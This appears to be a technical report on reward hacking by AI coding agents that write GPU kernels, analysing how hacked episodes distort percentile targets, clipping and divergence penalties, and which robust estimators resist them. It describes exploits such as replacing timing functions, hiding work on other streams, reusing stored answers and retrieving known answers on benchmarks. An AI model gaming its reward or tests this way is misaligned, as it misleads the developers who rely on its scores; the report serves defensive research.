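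Their last safeguard limits the damage from hacks that get through. They subtract the mean from each reward, divide by the standard deviation, and clip the result at 1.5. In a window with one return of 10,000 and 99 clean ones, the hack would score about 9.9 before clipping and 1.5 after. But the hack also inflates the standard deviation to about 995, so clean returns of 3.5 and 5 end up only 0.0015 apart, and clipping afterward doesn't restore the difference between them.

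Other developers put the limit in the reward itself. The reward in *Kevin* has no upper limit. It is the speedup plus 0.3 for a correct kernel, so an undetected hack would earn 10,000.3. For a correct kernel, Tehrani and colleagues instead use

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(speedup − 0.8)).

A kernel that matches the baseline earns 0.55, a speedup of 3.5 earns 0.94, and speedups of 120 and 10,000 both earn practically 1. Like Petersen and colleagues' squashed rewards, these rewards limit the weight of a hack, but they also remove almost any reason to raise a legitimate kernel's speedup from 10 to 120. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Its profits really are heavy-tailed, and if its rewards were clipped, it would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

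Tehrani and colleagues also describe hacks whose speedups would not be unusually large. One calls the standard routine that the model was supposed to replace, so its speedup should be about 1. Others add zeros to the data or run a new kernel and ignore its output. Their system first checks that the program can reach a new kernel when it runs, then uses another model to look for signs of cheating.

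Nvidia's *SOL-ExecBench*, released in March 2026, gives the most detailed count of hacks by type. Its checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent of the total. The most common hack, with 259 cases, was computing in a less precise number format than the problem required. Another 134 submissions replaced the timing functions, 100 hid work on other streams, and 67 reused stored answers. Lower precision probably gives a much smaller speedup than a broken timer, so the most common hack may also be one of the hardest to detect from the return alone.

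A speedup that exceeds the limit implied by the benchmark's estimate of the fastest possible running time is a better warning sign of hacking than a large speedup. A speedup of 120 is plausible if the hardware would allow 200, but a speedup of 4 is suspicious if the hardware would allow only 3. The estimate is based on the shape of the data but not the values, so a legitimate program that takes advantage of repeated values could beat it.

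Given these figures, a hacked share of 1 per cent seems optimistic for this kind of work. The 32.8 per cent in *CUDA-L1* is a share of the programs chosen for evaluation, while the 14.5 per cent in *SOL-ExecBench* is a share of all submissions and includes only the hacks that Nvidia's checks caught. Both are far above 1 per cent, though neither is an estimate of h for some other agent.

### Raising the threshold

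Even if an agent cannot identify hacks, very high returns might still mostly come from very good work. Kwa and colleagues worked out when this is true. They write the recorded reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an outcome and X is the error in measuring it. The agent accepts any outcome with U of at least t, and the researchers study how the average of V changes as t rises. They note that this setup could describe a satisficing agent that picks at random among acceptable actions.

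Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It assumes that X and V are independent and that V has a finite mean. It also assumes that X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail. This means that for large x, the sum of two independent errors is twice as likely to exceed x as a single error is. Finally, V must have a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that for some p > 1

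t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0.

Under these assumptions, the average of V among accepted outcomes approaches its ordinary average as t rises. Selection only picks out large errors, so the agent does no better than its starting policy.

Theorem 6 covers very light-tailed errors. X and V must again be independent, and V must have a finite mean and no upper limit. The error's tail must fall so fast that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) → 0. The average of V among accepted outcomes then grows without limit. A normal error meets this condition, but an exponential error doesn't, because its ratio stays at 1/e. An exponential error is also not subexponential, so neither theorem applies to it.

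Both theorems describe a limit, and a target at the 90th percentile is far from it. To see what happens at ordinary thresholds, suppose V is standard normal, the heavy-tailed error has the Pareto distribution from the running example, and the light-tailed error is also standard normal.

| Share of outcomes accepted | Average true value, heavy-tailed error | Average true value, light-tailed error |
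|---|---|---|
| 8 per cent | 0.66 | 1.31 |
| 1 per cent | 0.21 | 1.88 |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.02 | 2.80 |

With the heavy-tailed error, accepting the top 8 per cent still helps, but only half as much as with the light-tailed one. Being more selective than that makes things worse. If t is 100, an error above 99 is only about 2 per cent more common than an error above 100, so an outcome with V = 1 has hardly any advantage over one with V = 0. Large normal errors are so rare that a large total almost has to include a large V. The heavy-tailed case is therefore a reason to choose a moderate percentile, separate from the shortage of data at high ones.

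The weak point is the assumption of independence, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be violated in practice. An exploit violates it badly. A program that skips its computation has an enormous error because it does no useful work, so the episodes an agent accepts could be worse than those of its starting policy.

Light tails don't guarantee a good result when the error depends on V. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, V is standard normal, and the error has mean zero at every value of V. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. As the threshold rises, the average V among accepted outcomes falls to zero, because a mediocre outcome with a large error is more common than an excellent one.

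An exploit that always gives a return of 10,000 is a bounded error, so Theorem 5 does not apply to it, but it has a similar effect over the relevant range of thresholds. With h at 1 per cent, raising the threshold from 10 to 100 increases the hacked share of accepted episodes from about half to 99 per cent.

### Penalties for moving away from the starting policy

Language model training often penalizes a new policy P for departing from the starting policy Q. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under Q are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy makes extreme rewards slightly more common and leaves everything else almost unchanged.

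In the running example, suppose the new policy raises the chance of a return above 10,000 from one in a hundred million to one in a hundred. The mean rises by about 200, and the KL divergence is 0.13. Raising the chance of a return above a million from one in a trillion to one in ten thousand adds the same 200 to the mean, but the KL divergence is only 0.0017.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose using the Rényi divergence instead. For an order a greater than 1, it is

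D(a) = [1/(a − 1)] × log E[(P/Q)^a],

where E is the average under the starting policy. As a approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders penalise a large ratio P/Q more heavily, even if it affects very few outcomes. At order 2, both of the changes just described have a divergence of 9.2, so moving further into the tail no longer makes the change cheaper.

The two penalties lead to different policies. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ depends on the strength of the penalty. Under a limit on the Rényi divergence, the best policy drops every outcome below some threshold t and multiplies the rest by a factor proportional to

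(r − t)^(1/(a − 1)).

At order 2, the factor is the excess over the threshold, which is the same weight that Petersen and colleagues' risk-seeking method uses. If the threshold t is 3, a return of 10,000 counts 9,997 times as much as a clean return of 4. At order 4 it counts about 22 times as much, and at order 10 about 3 times. As the order goes to infinity, the weights become equal and the policy becomes a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top share of outcomes.

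Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits how far the average recorded reward can rise. Their proof assumes a sub-Weibull tail, meaning that the chance of exceeding x falls at least as fast as e^(−(x/K)^θ), up to a constant, for some positive K and θ. This includes some heavy tails but not Pareto tails, which fall more slowly. For Pareto rewards with tail exponent α, Hölder's inequality gives a finite limit when a/(a − 1) is less than α, where a is the order of the divergence. If α = 2, the order must be above 2. In both cases the limit applies to the recorded reward, so a policy could stay within it without doing anything useful.

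In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the scores of a small reward model. They used a stronger reward model, which played no part in training, as a proxy for true quality. Common reward models appear to be light-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues also found, so Zhang and colleagues made the tail heavier by raising the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10. This exaggerates the extremes while preserving the ranking of the responses.

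Under the KL penalty, the score used in training kept rising as the model moved away from its starting policy, but the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score generally rose and levelled off.

They found the same pattern in an experiment closer to reward hacking, in which a model searched for strings of tokens, often nonsensical, that a reward model would score highly. With the KL penalty, the targeted score kept rising while another reward model's score began to fall. With orders 2 and 4, both scores rose and then levelled off.

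The experiments don't fully separate the effect of the penalty's type from that of its strength. Zhang and colleagues multiplied every divergence by the same coefficient, and the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises. The higher orders therefore penalised any given change at least as much as KL did, which could explain part of the stability. Zhang and colleagues also measured quality in both experiments with another reward model, not human judgement.

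A Rényi penalty should work best against exploits that the starting policy almost never uses. If a policy switches entirely to an exploit that the starting policy used in a share m of episodes, its divergence from the starting policy is −log(m) at every order. This is 4.6 for m = 0.01, but it would be only 1.1 for the timer exploit in *CUDA-L1*, which 32.8 per cent of programs used. Zhang and colleagues' result implies that if the exploit has the highest reward, the best policy under a divergence limit of −log(m) or more is to use the exploit every time.

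## How far hacked episodes move a sample percentile

One hack in a window of 100 barely moves X(90) because a percentile depends on the ranks of the returns, not their sizes. How many hacks it takes to move a percentile far depends mainly on how many returns lie above it. The hacked shares in the benchmarks for kernel-writing agents were much larger than one in 100, at 14.5 and 32.8 per cent.

### The shift formula

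Suppose a share h of returns is hacked and every hacked return is larger than every clean one. Let F(x) be the share of clean returns at or below x. If x is in the clean range, the share of all returns at or below x is (1 − h)F(x), since the hacks all lie higher. The measured percentile is the x at which this share equals p. There F(x) = p/(1 − h), so

measured percentile = Q(p/(1 − h)).

If 5 per cent of episodes are hacked, an agent that aims at the 90th percentile of all returns is aiming at the 94.7th percentile of clean returns (0.9/0.95 ≈ 0.947).

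For Pareto returns, Q(p) = (1 − p)^(−1/α). Dividing the measured percentile by the true one gives the factor by which hacking inflates the target:

[(1 − p)(1 − h)/(1 − p − h)]^(1/α).

The factors for the running example, where α = 2, are as follows. A dash means that h has reached 1 − p, so the formula no longer gives a finite answer.

| Hacked share h | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
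|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.41 |
| 1 per cent | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 | – |
| 5 per cent | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.38 | – |
| 9 per cent | 1.05 | 1.19 | 3.02 | – |
| 20 per cent | 1.15 | 2.00 | – | – |

A tenth of the returns lie above the 90th percentile. When 9 per cent of episodes are hacked, hacks account for nine-tenths of those returns, and the target rises from 3.16 to 9.54. A heavier tail increases the shift because the clean percentiles near the top are further apart. At h = 5 per cent, the factor of 1.38 becomes 1.53 if α = 1.5 and 1.24 if α = 3.

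Hacked returns have their full effect on the measured percentile as long as they lie above it, even if some clean returns are higher. At h = 1 per cent, the measured 90th percentile is 3.32 whether the exploit returns 4 or 10,000. At h = 5 per cent, an exploit that returns 10,000 raises it to 4.36, but one that returns 4 raises it only to 4, because the percentile then falls among the hacked returns.

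Hacks that earn less than the target push it down, to Q((p − h)/(1 − h)). This effect is much weaker at high percentiles. If 5 per cent of episodes are hacked and all of them earn less than the target, the 90th percentile falls only from 3.16 to 3.08.

Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, proved the same result for the median. They studied a learner that looks for the option with the highest median payoff when a share of the payoffs it sees may be arbitrarily wrong. The largest shift they found is the greater of the two values given by the formulas above with p = 1/2.

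They also showed that collecting more data doesn't remove the problem. Suppose clean values are uniform between −1 and 1, and the other 10 per cent of the data are contamination spread evenly over the 0.11 on each side of that range. The combined data are then uniform between −1.11 and 1.11. They would have the same distribution if the clean range were centred anywhere between −0.11 and 0.11 and contamination filled the rest, so we couldn't identify the true centre even from an infinite sample.

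So far we have assumed that hacking happens in random episodes. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, reports that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. Such an agent would hack mostly in episodes that would otherwise have scored badly, so the clean returns left in the window would be better than average. In the worst case, hacks replace only returns below the target, and the measured percentile is Q(p + h). For the 90th percentile with h = 5 per cent, this is 4.47, compared with 4.36 under random hacking. The difference matters more for the median, where selective hacking can roughly double a small shift. Altschuler and colleagues found a similar factor of two when they let an adversary choose which payoffs to corrupt.

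### Influence and breakdown

Statisticians have two standard measures of how bad data affect an estimate. The first, the influence function, applies to very small amounts of bad data. If a share h of the clean distribution is replaced with returns of value z, the influence function is the initial rate at which the estimate changes as h rises from zero. For the mean, this rate is z minus the clean mean, so with a clean mean of 2, a return of 10,000 has an influence of 9,998. Multiplying by h = 0.01 gives the rise of about 100 that we saw when one hack entered the window.

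For a percentile, Prendergast and Staudte (2015), in *When large n is not enough*, give the influence function as

p/f(Q(p)) if z is above Q(p), and −(1 − p)/f(Q(p)) if z is below it,

where f is the density of clean returns. The value z decides only which of the two cases applies. In the running example, the density at 3.16 is 0.063, so the influence of any return above the 90th percentile is 14.2, and the influence of any return below it is −1.6.

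This approximation is accurate only for small hacked shares. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) notes this limit for the approach in general. At h = 1 per cent, the approximation predicts a rise of 0.14 in the target, and the exact rise is 0.15. At 5 per cent, it predicts 0.71, and the exact rise is 1.20. At 9 per cent, it predicts 1.3, and the exact rise is 6.4.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of 100 returns it is 1 per cent, because a single return can move the mean by any amount. For a percentile at level p in a large sample, Prendergast and Staudte give it as the smaller of p and 1 − p. Bad data can push the percentile towards infinity if they make up more than 1 − p of the sample, and can pull it to the bottom of the range if they make up at least p. The breakdown point for a target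 at the 90th percentile is therefore 10 per cent.

The nearest-rank rule takes X(90), the 90th smallest return, as the 90th percentile of a window of 100. If ten episodes are hacked, X(90) is the highest of the 90 clean returns, typically around 11. If eleven are hacked, X(90) is 10,000, and the size of the exploit's return, which made no difference with fewer hacks, sets the target. The 99th percentile is X(99), so two hacked episodes are enough to make it fail.

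Papers define the breakdown point differently for small samples. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) uses the largest share of values that can be replaced without the estimate failing, which is 10 per cent here instead of 11. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* adds bad values to a clean sample instead of replacing any. With 100 clean returns, the 90th percentile then fails once twelve hacked returns are added, and 12/112 is 10.7 per cent. All three versions approach 10 per cent as the window grows.

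A return with several components, such as speed and accuracy, has no single obvious ranking, but a similar limit can still hold. In *On the breakdown point of transport-based quantiles*, Avella-Medina and González-Sanz (2024) proved that, under one definition of percentiles in several dimensions, points at depth τ have a breakdown point of τ. Depth runs from 0 at the outer edge to 1/2 at the median.

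### Interpolation conventions

Most software doesn't use the nearest-rank rule by default. SAS's *Sample quantiles* (2017), which follows a 1996 comparison by Rob Hyndman and Yanan Fan, describes nine definitions in common use. Three pick or average ranked values by rounding, and six interpolate between neighbouring ranks. The choice of definition seldom matters much on clean data, but it can change the 99th percentile by a factor of almost a thousand when the window contains one hack.

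NumPy, a widely used numerical library for Python, interpolates linearly by default. It locates the percentile at rank

1 + p(n − 1)

in a sample of n values. For the 99th percentile of 100 values, the rank is 99.01, so the estimate is 0.99 × X(99) + 0.01 × X(100). After the hack, X(100) is 10,000 and X(99) is the highest clean return, typically around 12. One per cent of 10,000 is 100, which brings the estimate to roughly 110. A designer who knew that X(99) survives one hack would not expect this.

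The other conventions give the largest return anywhere from no weight to almost all of it.

| Convention for the 99th percentile of 100 returns | Weight on the largest return | Clean window | After one hacked episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest rank | 0 | about 8 | about 12 |
| Linear | 0.01 | about 8 | about 110 |
| Hazen | 0.5 | about 10 | about 5,000 |
| Median-unbiased | 0.66 | about 11 | about 6,600 |
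| Weibull | 0.99 | about 12 | about 9,900 |

The linear rule is also the default in R, though R's documentation notes that Hyndman and Fan recommended the median-unbiased rule. Python's statistics module defaults to the "exclusive" method, which Abel, in a mailing-list discussion of NumPy's options, identifies as the sixth of the nine definitions, the Weibull rule in the table. According to *bpo-36546*, a revision of the module's documentation, the method is for samples from a population that may contain more extreme values than the sample does. This is sensible for a heavy tail, but it makes the 99th percentile almost equal to the maximum, which may be a hack.

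Interpolation also reduces by one the number of hacks the 90th percentile can tolerate. In a window of 100, the linear rule puts the percentile at rank 90.1, so X(91) gets a tenth of the weight. With ten hacks, X(90) is still clean, but X(91) is a hacked return of 10,000, and the estimate is about 1,010.

A designer can avoid this by setting the software to use the nearest-rank rule. A window of 101 episodes also works under the linear rule, because the 90th and 99th percentiles then fall exactly on ranks 91 and 100. The next return gets no weight, so the 90th percentile fails at eleven hacks and the 99th at two, as before.

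### Sampling error

A percentile estimated from 100 returns would be uncertain even if no episode were hacked. In a large sample, Prendergast and Staudte give its variance as approximately p(1 − p)/(n f²), where f is again the density at the true percentile. For a Pareto distribution, the density at Q(p) is α(1 − p)/Q(p). Substituting this and taking the square root gives the standard error as a fraction of the true percentile:

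relative standard error = (1/α) × √(p/(n(1 − p))).

For clean Pareto returns with a minimum of 1, α = 2 and n = 100, the standard error of a sample percentile is about 5 per cent of the true value for the median, 15 per cent for the 90th percentile and 50 per cent for the 99th. In nine out of ten clean windows, the 90th smallest return, X(90), would fall between about 2.5 and 4.0, and the 99th smallest, X(99), between about 4.6 and 17.

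Estimates based on percentiles become more precise only slowly as the sample grows. Prendergast and Staudte simulated estimates of the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th, a common measure of income inequality. One of their test distributions was the running example's Pareto distribution shifted down by 1, which has a true ratio of about 40. Even with 10,000 observations, the 95 per cent confidence intervals were 5.9 wide on average. The ratio is noisier than the 90th percentile alone, mostly because the 10th percentile of the shifted distribution is close to zero.

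When 1 per cent of episodes are hacked, the target shifts by 5 per cent. That is a third of the 15 per cent standard error, so nobody could detect it by looking at the target. When 5 per cent are hacked, the target shifts by 38 per cent, or about two and a half standard errors.

Sampling error makes the target too high in some windows and too low in others, whereas these hacks always push it up. A longer window also reduces the sampling error but not the shift from a constant hacked share. For small h, the relative shift is about ph/(α(1 − p)). Setting this equal to the relative standard error gives the hacked share at which the two are the same size:

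h = √((1 − p)/(pn)).

For the 90th percentile, the shift caused by hacked episodes equals the standard error of the sample percentile at a hacked share of about 3 per cent when n = 100, 1 per cent when n = 1,000 and 0.3 per cent when n = 10,000. These shares don't depend on the tail exponent, because it cancels out. In a window of 10,000 episodes, hacking in 1 per cent of them would therefore move the percentile more than sampling error typically does.

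*A universal robustification procedure* (2022) proves more generally that a sample percentile keeps its usual sampling distribution if the number of contaminated values grows more slowly than √n. The contaminated values can be anything, but the clean density must be continuous and positive at the true percentile. An agent that hacks in a fixed share of its episodes fails the √n condition, because the number of hacked episodes grows in proportion to n.

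The number of hacks in a window also varies by chance. If the agent hacks independently in 8 per cent of episodes, a window of 100 contains eight hacks on average, but about one window in six contains eleven or more, which is enough to break the 90th percentile. In a window of 1,000, it takes 101 hacks to break the percentile, and only about 1 per cent of windows contain that many. The 99th percentile breaks much more easily. With a hacked share of 1 per cent, about 26 per cent of windows of 100 contain at least two hacks, which is enough to break it.

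### Applying the formula to reported hacked shares

With the 32.8 per cent hacked share from *CUDA-L1*, the formula puts the measured median at the clean 74.4th percentile (0.5/0.672 = 0.744). In the running example, this would raise the target of an agent that aims at its median return from 1.41 to 1.98. The measured 75th percentile would already have broken down, because the hacked share is more than 25 per cent.

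Li and colleagues' published speedups show the same pattern. Their 75th percentile was about three times as high with the timing flaw as after correction. The formula overstates the shift in their median. It predicts a median close to 2.25, the corrected 75th percentile, but the measured median was 1.81. Some hacked programs probably had speedups below the median, which would reduce the shift.

*SOL-ExecBench* rejected 14.5 per cent of submissions, which is also above the breakdown point of the 90th percentile. But some of those hacks, such as lower numerical precision, may not have outranked honest work. The three main ways of faking the measured time (replacing timing functions, hiding work on other streams and reusing stored answers) add up to 7.4 per cent. If only those three outranked honest work, the 90th percentile would not break down, but the formula with α = 2 gives an inflation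 factor of 1.89, which would raise the target from 3.16 to about 6.

The share of hacked episodes can be much higher in other kinds of programming. Rogero cites an audit by Cursor, a coding-tools company, of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a software benchmark. The auditing model judged that in 63 per cent of the successful solutions, Claude had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out. A hacked solution to a pass-or-fail task gets the same score as an honest one, so the shift formula doesn't apply directly. If 63 per cent of kernel returns were hacked and outranked the rest, every percentile above the 37th, including the median, would be a hacked return.

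### Choosing the percentile and the window

To keep a target from breaking down at a hacked share h, a designer needs p below 1 − h. This is only a minimum requirement, because a target can become useless well before it breaks down. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) study shifts short of breakdown by counting how many observations must change to move an estimate by a chosen amount. Their definition applies to any estimator, and for a percentile the count can be read off a sorted clean window. In the worst case, m hacks replace m returns below the target, and X(90) becomes what used to be X(90 + m). In a typical window from the running example, X(90) is about 3.1 and X(95) is about 4.2. Five hacks are therefore enough to raise the target by 1, though breaking it takes eleven.

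We can also solve the shift formula for p. If the designer accepts inflation by a factor of at most c, the share of returns above the target must satisfy

1 − p ≥ c^α × h/(c^α − 1 + h).

For α = 2, this gives the following limits.

| Hacked share to tolerate | Highest percentile inflated by at most 10 per cent | Highest percentile inflated by at most 50 per cent | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 94.5th | 98.2th | 99th |
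| 5 per cent | 76.7th | 91.3th | 95th |
| 10 per cent | 61.0th | 83.3th | 90th |
| 14.5 per cent | 50.6th | 76.6th | 85.5th |
| 32.8 per cent | 26.2th | 53.2th | 67.2th |

For small hacked shares, the share of returns above the target must be about six times the hacked share to keep the inflation to 10 per cent, and about twice the hacked share to keep it to 50 per cent. Lowering the percentile for this protection makes the target less ambitious. Moving from the 90th percentile to the 76.7th, for example, lowers the clean target from 3.16 to 2.07. A designer unsure of the tail exponent should assume a low one, because the limit falls from 76.7 to 71.7 if α is 1.5 instead of 2. If the designer knew h exactly, first discarding that share of the largest returns (trimming) would undo the shift without lowering p.

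Once p is settled, the standard error determines how long the window needs to be. For a relative standard error of at most s,

n ≥ p/(α² s² (1 − p)).

With α = 2, estimating the 76.7th percentile to a standard error of 10 per cent takes 82 episodes, compared with 225 for the 90th and 2,475 for the 99th. A lower percentile therefore needs fewer episodes, and it also tolerates more hacks.

A longer window contains more outdated returns, but it protects the target from short bursts of hacking. Twenty hacked episodes in a row would fill a fifth of a window of 100, so a hacked return would set its 90th percentile. In a window of 1,000, they would raise the target by only about 11 per cent.

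## Trimmed, averaged and blocked percentiles

A designer who suspects hacks in the window might trim it, discarding the largest few returns before computing an estimate from the rest. This works well for a mean. After one hack in the running example, discarding the largest return brings the mean from about 102 back to about 2. It doesn't change the 90th percentile, because 90% of the remaining 99 returns is 89.1, which the nearest-rank rule rounds up to 90, so the estimate is still X(90).

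*Visible Tails* (2026), a study of learners that choose among options with heavy-tailed payoffs, estimates means by discarding the ℓ values furthest from zero and averaging the rest. It proves that this trimmed mean is close to the mean of a truncated version of the distribution, with probability at least 1 − 7e^(−ℓ/6). This lower bound is positive only when ℓ is at least 12. When 20 of 100 values are discarded, the probability is at least about 75 per cent.

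### Trimming lowers the percentile

Suppose we discard the top share d of a large sample. For any x below the cut, the share of the remaining returns at or below x is F(x)/(1 − d), where F(x) is the share in the whole sample. Setting this equal to p gives F(x) = p(1 − d), so

p-percentile after trimming = Q(p(1 − d)).

With d = 2 per cent, the 90th percentile of the remaining returns is the 88.2th percentile of the whole sample, and the clean target falls from 3.16 to 2.91. The designer could have got the same number by using the 88.2th percentile without trimming. Trimming only lowers the target and adds no information about which returns are hacked.

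If a share h of the sample is hacked and the hacks outrank all the clean returns, the shift formula turns this into Q(p(1 − d)/(1 − h)). For a target at the 90th percentile, the results are:

| Hacked share h | Discard nothing | Discard 2 per cent | Discard 5 per cent | Discard 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 | 2.91 | 2.63 | 2.29 |
| 1 per cent | 3.32 | 3.03 | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| 5 per cent | 4.36 | 3.74 | 3.16 | 2.60 |
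| 10 per cent | – | 7.07 | 4.47 | 3.16 |

When d equals h, the two factors cancel and the target is exactly right. When h is 5 per cent, discarding nothing makes the target 38 per cent too high, while discarding 10 per cent makes it 18 per cent too low, so it is safer to discard too much than too little.

The discarded returns don't have to be the hacked ones. Suppose 5 per cent of episodes use an exploit that returns 4. Clean returns above 4 make up about 6 per cent of the sample, so discarding the top 5 per cent removes only clean returns. The estimate is still 3.16, because it depends on how many hacked returns lie above the true percentile.

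Even if h were known, some error would remain with a window of 100. When h is 5 per cent, about one window in eight contains eight or more hacks, and in those windows the trimmed target, X(86), is typically 3.7 or higher. If the agent hacks only in episodes that would otherwise have fallen below the target, the target is still slightly high, at 3.24, even when exactly the right share is discarded.

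Winsorising replaces extreme values with a cap instead of discarding them. If we set the five largest returns equal to X(95), ranks 1 to 95 don't change and neither does the 90th percentile, so winsorising neither lowers the target nor protects it. It helps when an estimator gives weight to the largest return. For example, under NumPy's default rule, one hack raises the 99th percentile to about 110, and resetting the largest return to X(99) brings it back to about 12.

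A fixed cap chosen without using the data helps a little more. With eleven hacks in the window, X(90) is 10,000. If the designer knows that no legitimate kernel can exceed 50 and caps returns there, the broken target falls to 50. Clean episodes still beat that only once in 2,500 attempts.

### Averaging many order statistics

X(90) ignores the exact values of X(89) and X(91), although they are also evidence about the 90th percentile. Harrell and Davis (1982), in *A new distribution-free quantile estimator*, proposed a weighted average of all the order statistics. The weights come from a beta distribution, a curve on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters

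a = (n + 1)p and b = (n + 1)(1 − p).

We cut the interval into n equal pieces, and the weight on X(i) is the area under the curve over the i-th piece. For the 90th percentile of 100 returns, the largest weight is about 14 per cent, on X(91), and X(86) to X(95) together get about 92 per cent of the weight. *Weighted quantile estimators* (Akinshin, 2023) interprets each weight as the probability that the true percentile lies at that position in the sorted sample.

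Harrell's software documentation, *hdquantile*, describes the estimate as the limit of a bootstrap average. We draw 100 returns at random from the window, allowing repeats, and take the percentile of the draw. If we repeat this many times, the average of the results approaches the estimate.

The bootstrap also explains how a hacked return affects each percentile estimate, because some draws contain that return several times. About ten copies are needed to reach the 90th percentile of a draw, which almost never happens, and about five to reach the 95th. A single copy is enough for the 99th, and 63 per cent of draws contain at least one.

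| Percentile | True value | Weight on the largest return | Amount that a return of 10,000 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 3.16 | 0.000006 per cent | less than 0.001 |
| 95th | 4.47 | 0.3 per cent | about 30 |
| 99th | 10 | 63 per cent | about 6,300 |

The hack has little effect in the first row only because it returns no more than 10,000. A return of a billion would add about 60 to the estimate of the 90th percentile. The estimate also rises quickly with the number of hacks. With three returns of 10,000 in the window, the Harrell–Davis estimate is about 12, while X(90) is 3.7. With five, the estimate is about 260, while X(90) is 4.2. The estimator's breakdown point is zero because it gives every order statistic some weight.

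In exchange, the designer gets a less noisy estimate, though the size of the gain is disputed. Harrell and Davis reported that their estimator was generally much more efficient in small samples than estimates based on one or two order statistics, for both light and heavy tails. But *Kernel quantile estimators* (1990), a study of smoothed percentile estimators, concluded that even someone who knew the best estimator for each situation could expect an average efficiency gain of only 15 per cent. In the running example, that would reduce the standard error of the 90th percentile from about 15 per cent to about 14.

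According to *ANCOVA* (2015), the Harrell–Davis estimate of the median has a smaller standard error than the ordinary sample median when the data are normal or light-tailed, but a larger one when the tails are heavy enough.

### Trimming the average

Akinshin (2021), in *Trimmed Harrell-Davis quantile estimator based on the highest density interval*, tried to keep some of the Harrell-Davis estimator's efficiency without its fragility. The user chooses a width D and finds the interval of that width where the beta curve is highest. Order statistics outside the interval get no weight, and the other weights are scaled up to sum to 1. Akinshin recommends choosing D to give the breakdown point the problem requires, with D = 1/√n as a starting point if the user knows nothing about the data.

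One of Akinshin's examples has nine values from a standard normal distribution and a tenth equal to 100,000. The Harrell–Davis median is 51.9, although the outlier's weight is only 0.05 per cent. The trimmed version uses just the four middle values and gives 0.63.

In a larger test, Akinshin drew 10,000 samples of seven values from a mixture of two normal distributions, with 1 per cent of values coming from one that was a thousand times as wide as the other. The true median was zero. About 2 per cent of the Harrell–Davis estimates were off by more than 10, while the worst trimmed estimate was off by about 1.7. With a heavy-tailed Fréchet distribution, whose true median is 1.44, the largest estimates were 6,502 for Harrell–Davis, 42 for the ordinary median and 35 for the trimmed version. The 99th percentile of the estimates was slightly lower for the ordinary median, at 6.5, than for the trimmed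 version, at 7.2.

Akinshin also compared the estimators on twenty distributions, including the running example's Pareto distribution, at every percentile from the 1st to the 99th. The trimmed version was less efficient than Harrell–Davis for light tails but more efficient for heavy ones, and it usually beat the ordinary percentile. The samples had at most 20 values, so the results may not carry over to a window of 100.

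An estimate that resists outliers may still be vulnerable to hacks, which are more numerous and all on one side. For the 90th percentile of 100 returns, the default width is 0.1 and the interval runs almost exactly from 0.85 to 0.95. The estimate therefore averages X(86) to X(95), with a weight of about 0.005 per cent on X(96). Four hacks get no weight. A fifth becomes X(96) and adds about 0.5 to the target. A sixth becomes X(95), which has a weight of 5 per cent, and adds about 500, whereas X(90) alone withstands ten hacks.

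A narrower interval helps but can't quite match X(90), because the interval always includes the peak of the beta curve. That peak is at 0.908, which falls in X(91)'s share, and ten hacks are enough to reach X(91). The default width offers little protection at higher percentiles. At the 95th, the interval extends to 0.991 and includes part of the largest return's share, so one hack still adds about 12. At the 99th, the peak is at the very top of the range, so trimming removes only low returns.

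### Splitting the record into blocks

Unlike the earlier estimates, a blocked estimate depends on the order in which the returns arrived. This is useful because hacks often cluster in time, since an agent that finds an exploit may use it repeatedly until someone fixes it. We split the window into five blocks of 20 consecutive episodes, compute the 90th percentile of each block, and use the median of the five results as the target.

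Within a block, the nearest-rank rule picks the 18th smallest return, so a block fails when it contains three or more hacks. The median fails when three or more blocks fail. If an agent's 40 hacked episodes fill exactly two blocks, the median is the highest of the three clean blocks' percentiles, and the target typically rises from about 2.8 to about 3.6. The same 40 hacks would push the 90th percentile of the whole window to 10,000.

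The best-known estimator of this type is the median of means, which averages the values in each block. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) proves that its worst error for heavy-tailed data is within a constant factor of the best any estimator can achieve. For light-tailed data, it can fall short of the best. One step of the proof, which applies to blocks of any kind, shows that corrupting k blocks moves the median by at most k ranks among the clean block values. The paper's other results are about estimating a mean and don't extend to a high percentile.

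Jain and Orlitsky (2019) explain in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* why corruption is easier to handle when it is clustered. If someone can corrupt a share β of individual values, no method can guarantee a total error below β in the estimated probabilities, however much data there is. If the corruption is confined to a share β of whole batches of n values each, the limit falls to β/√(2n). When two in five are corrupted and each batch has 20 values, the limit is 0.4 for individual values and 0.06 for batches. With three large batches, one of them bad, we could for instance average the two that agree most closely. Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm works whenever fewer than half the batches are bad.

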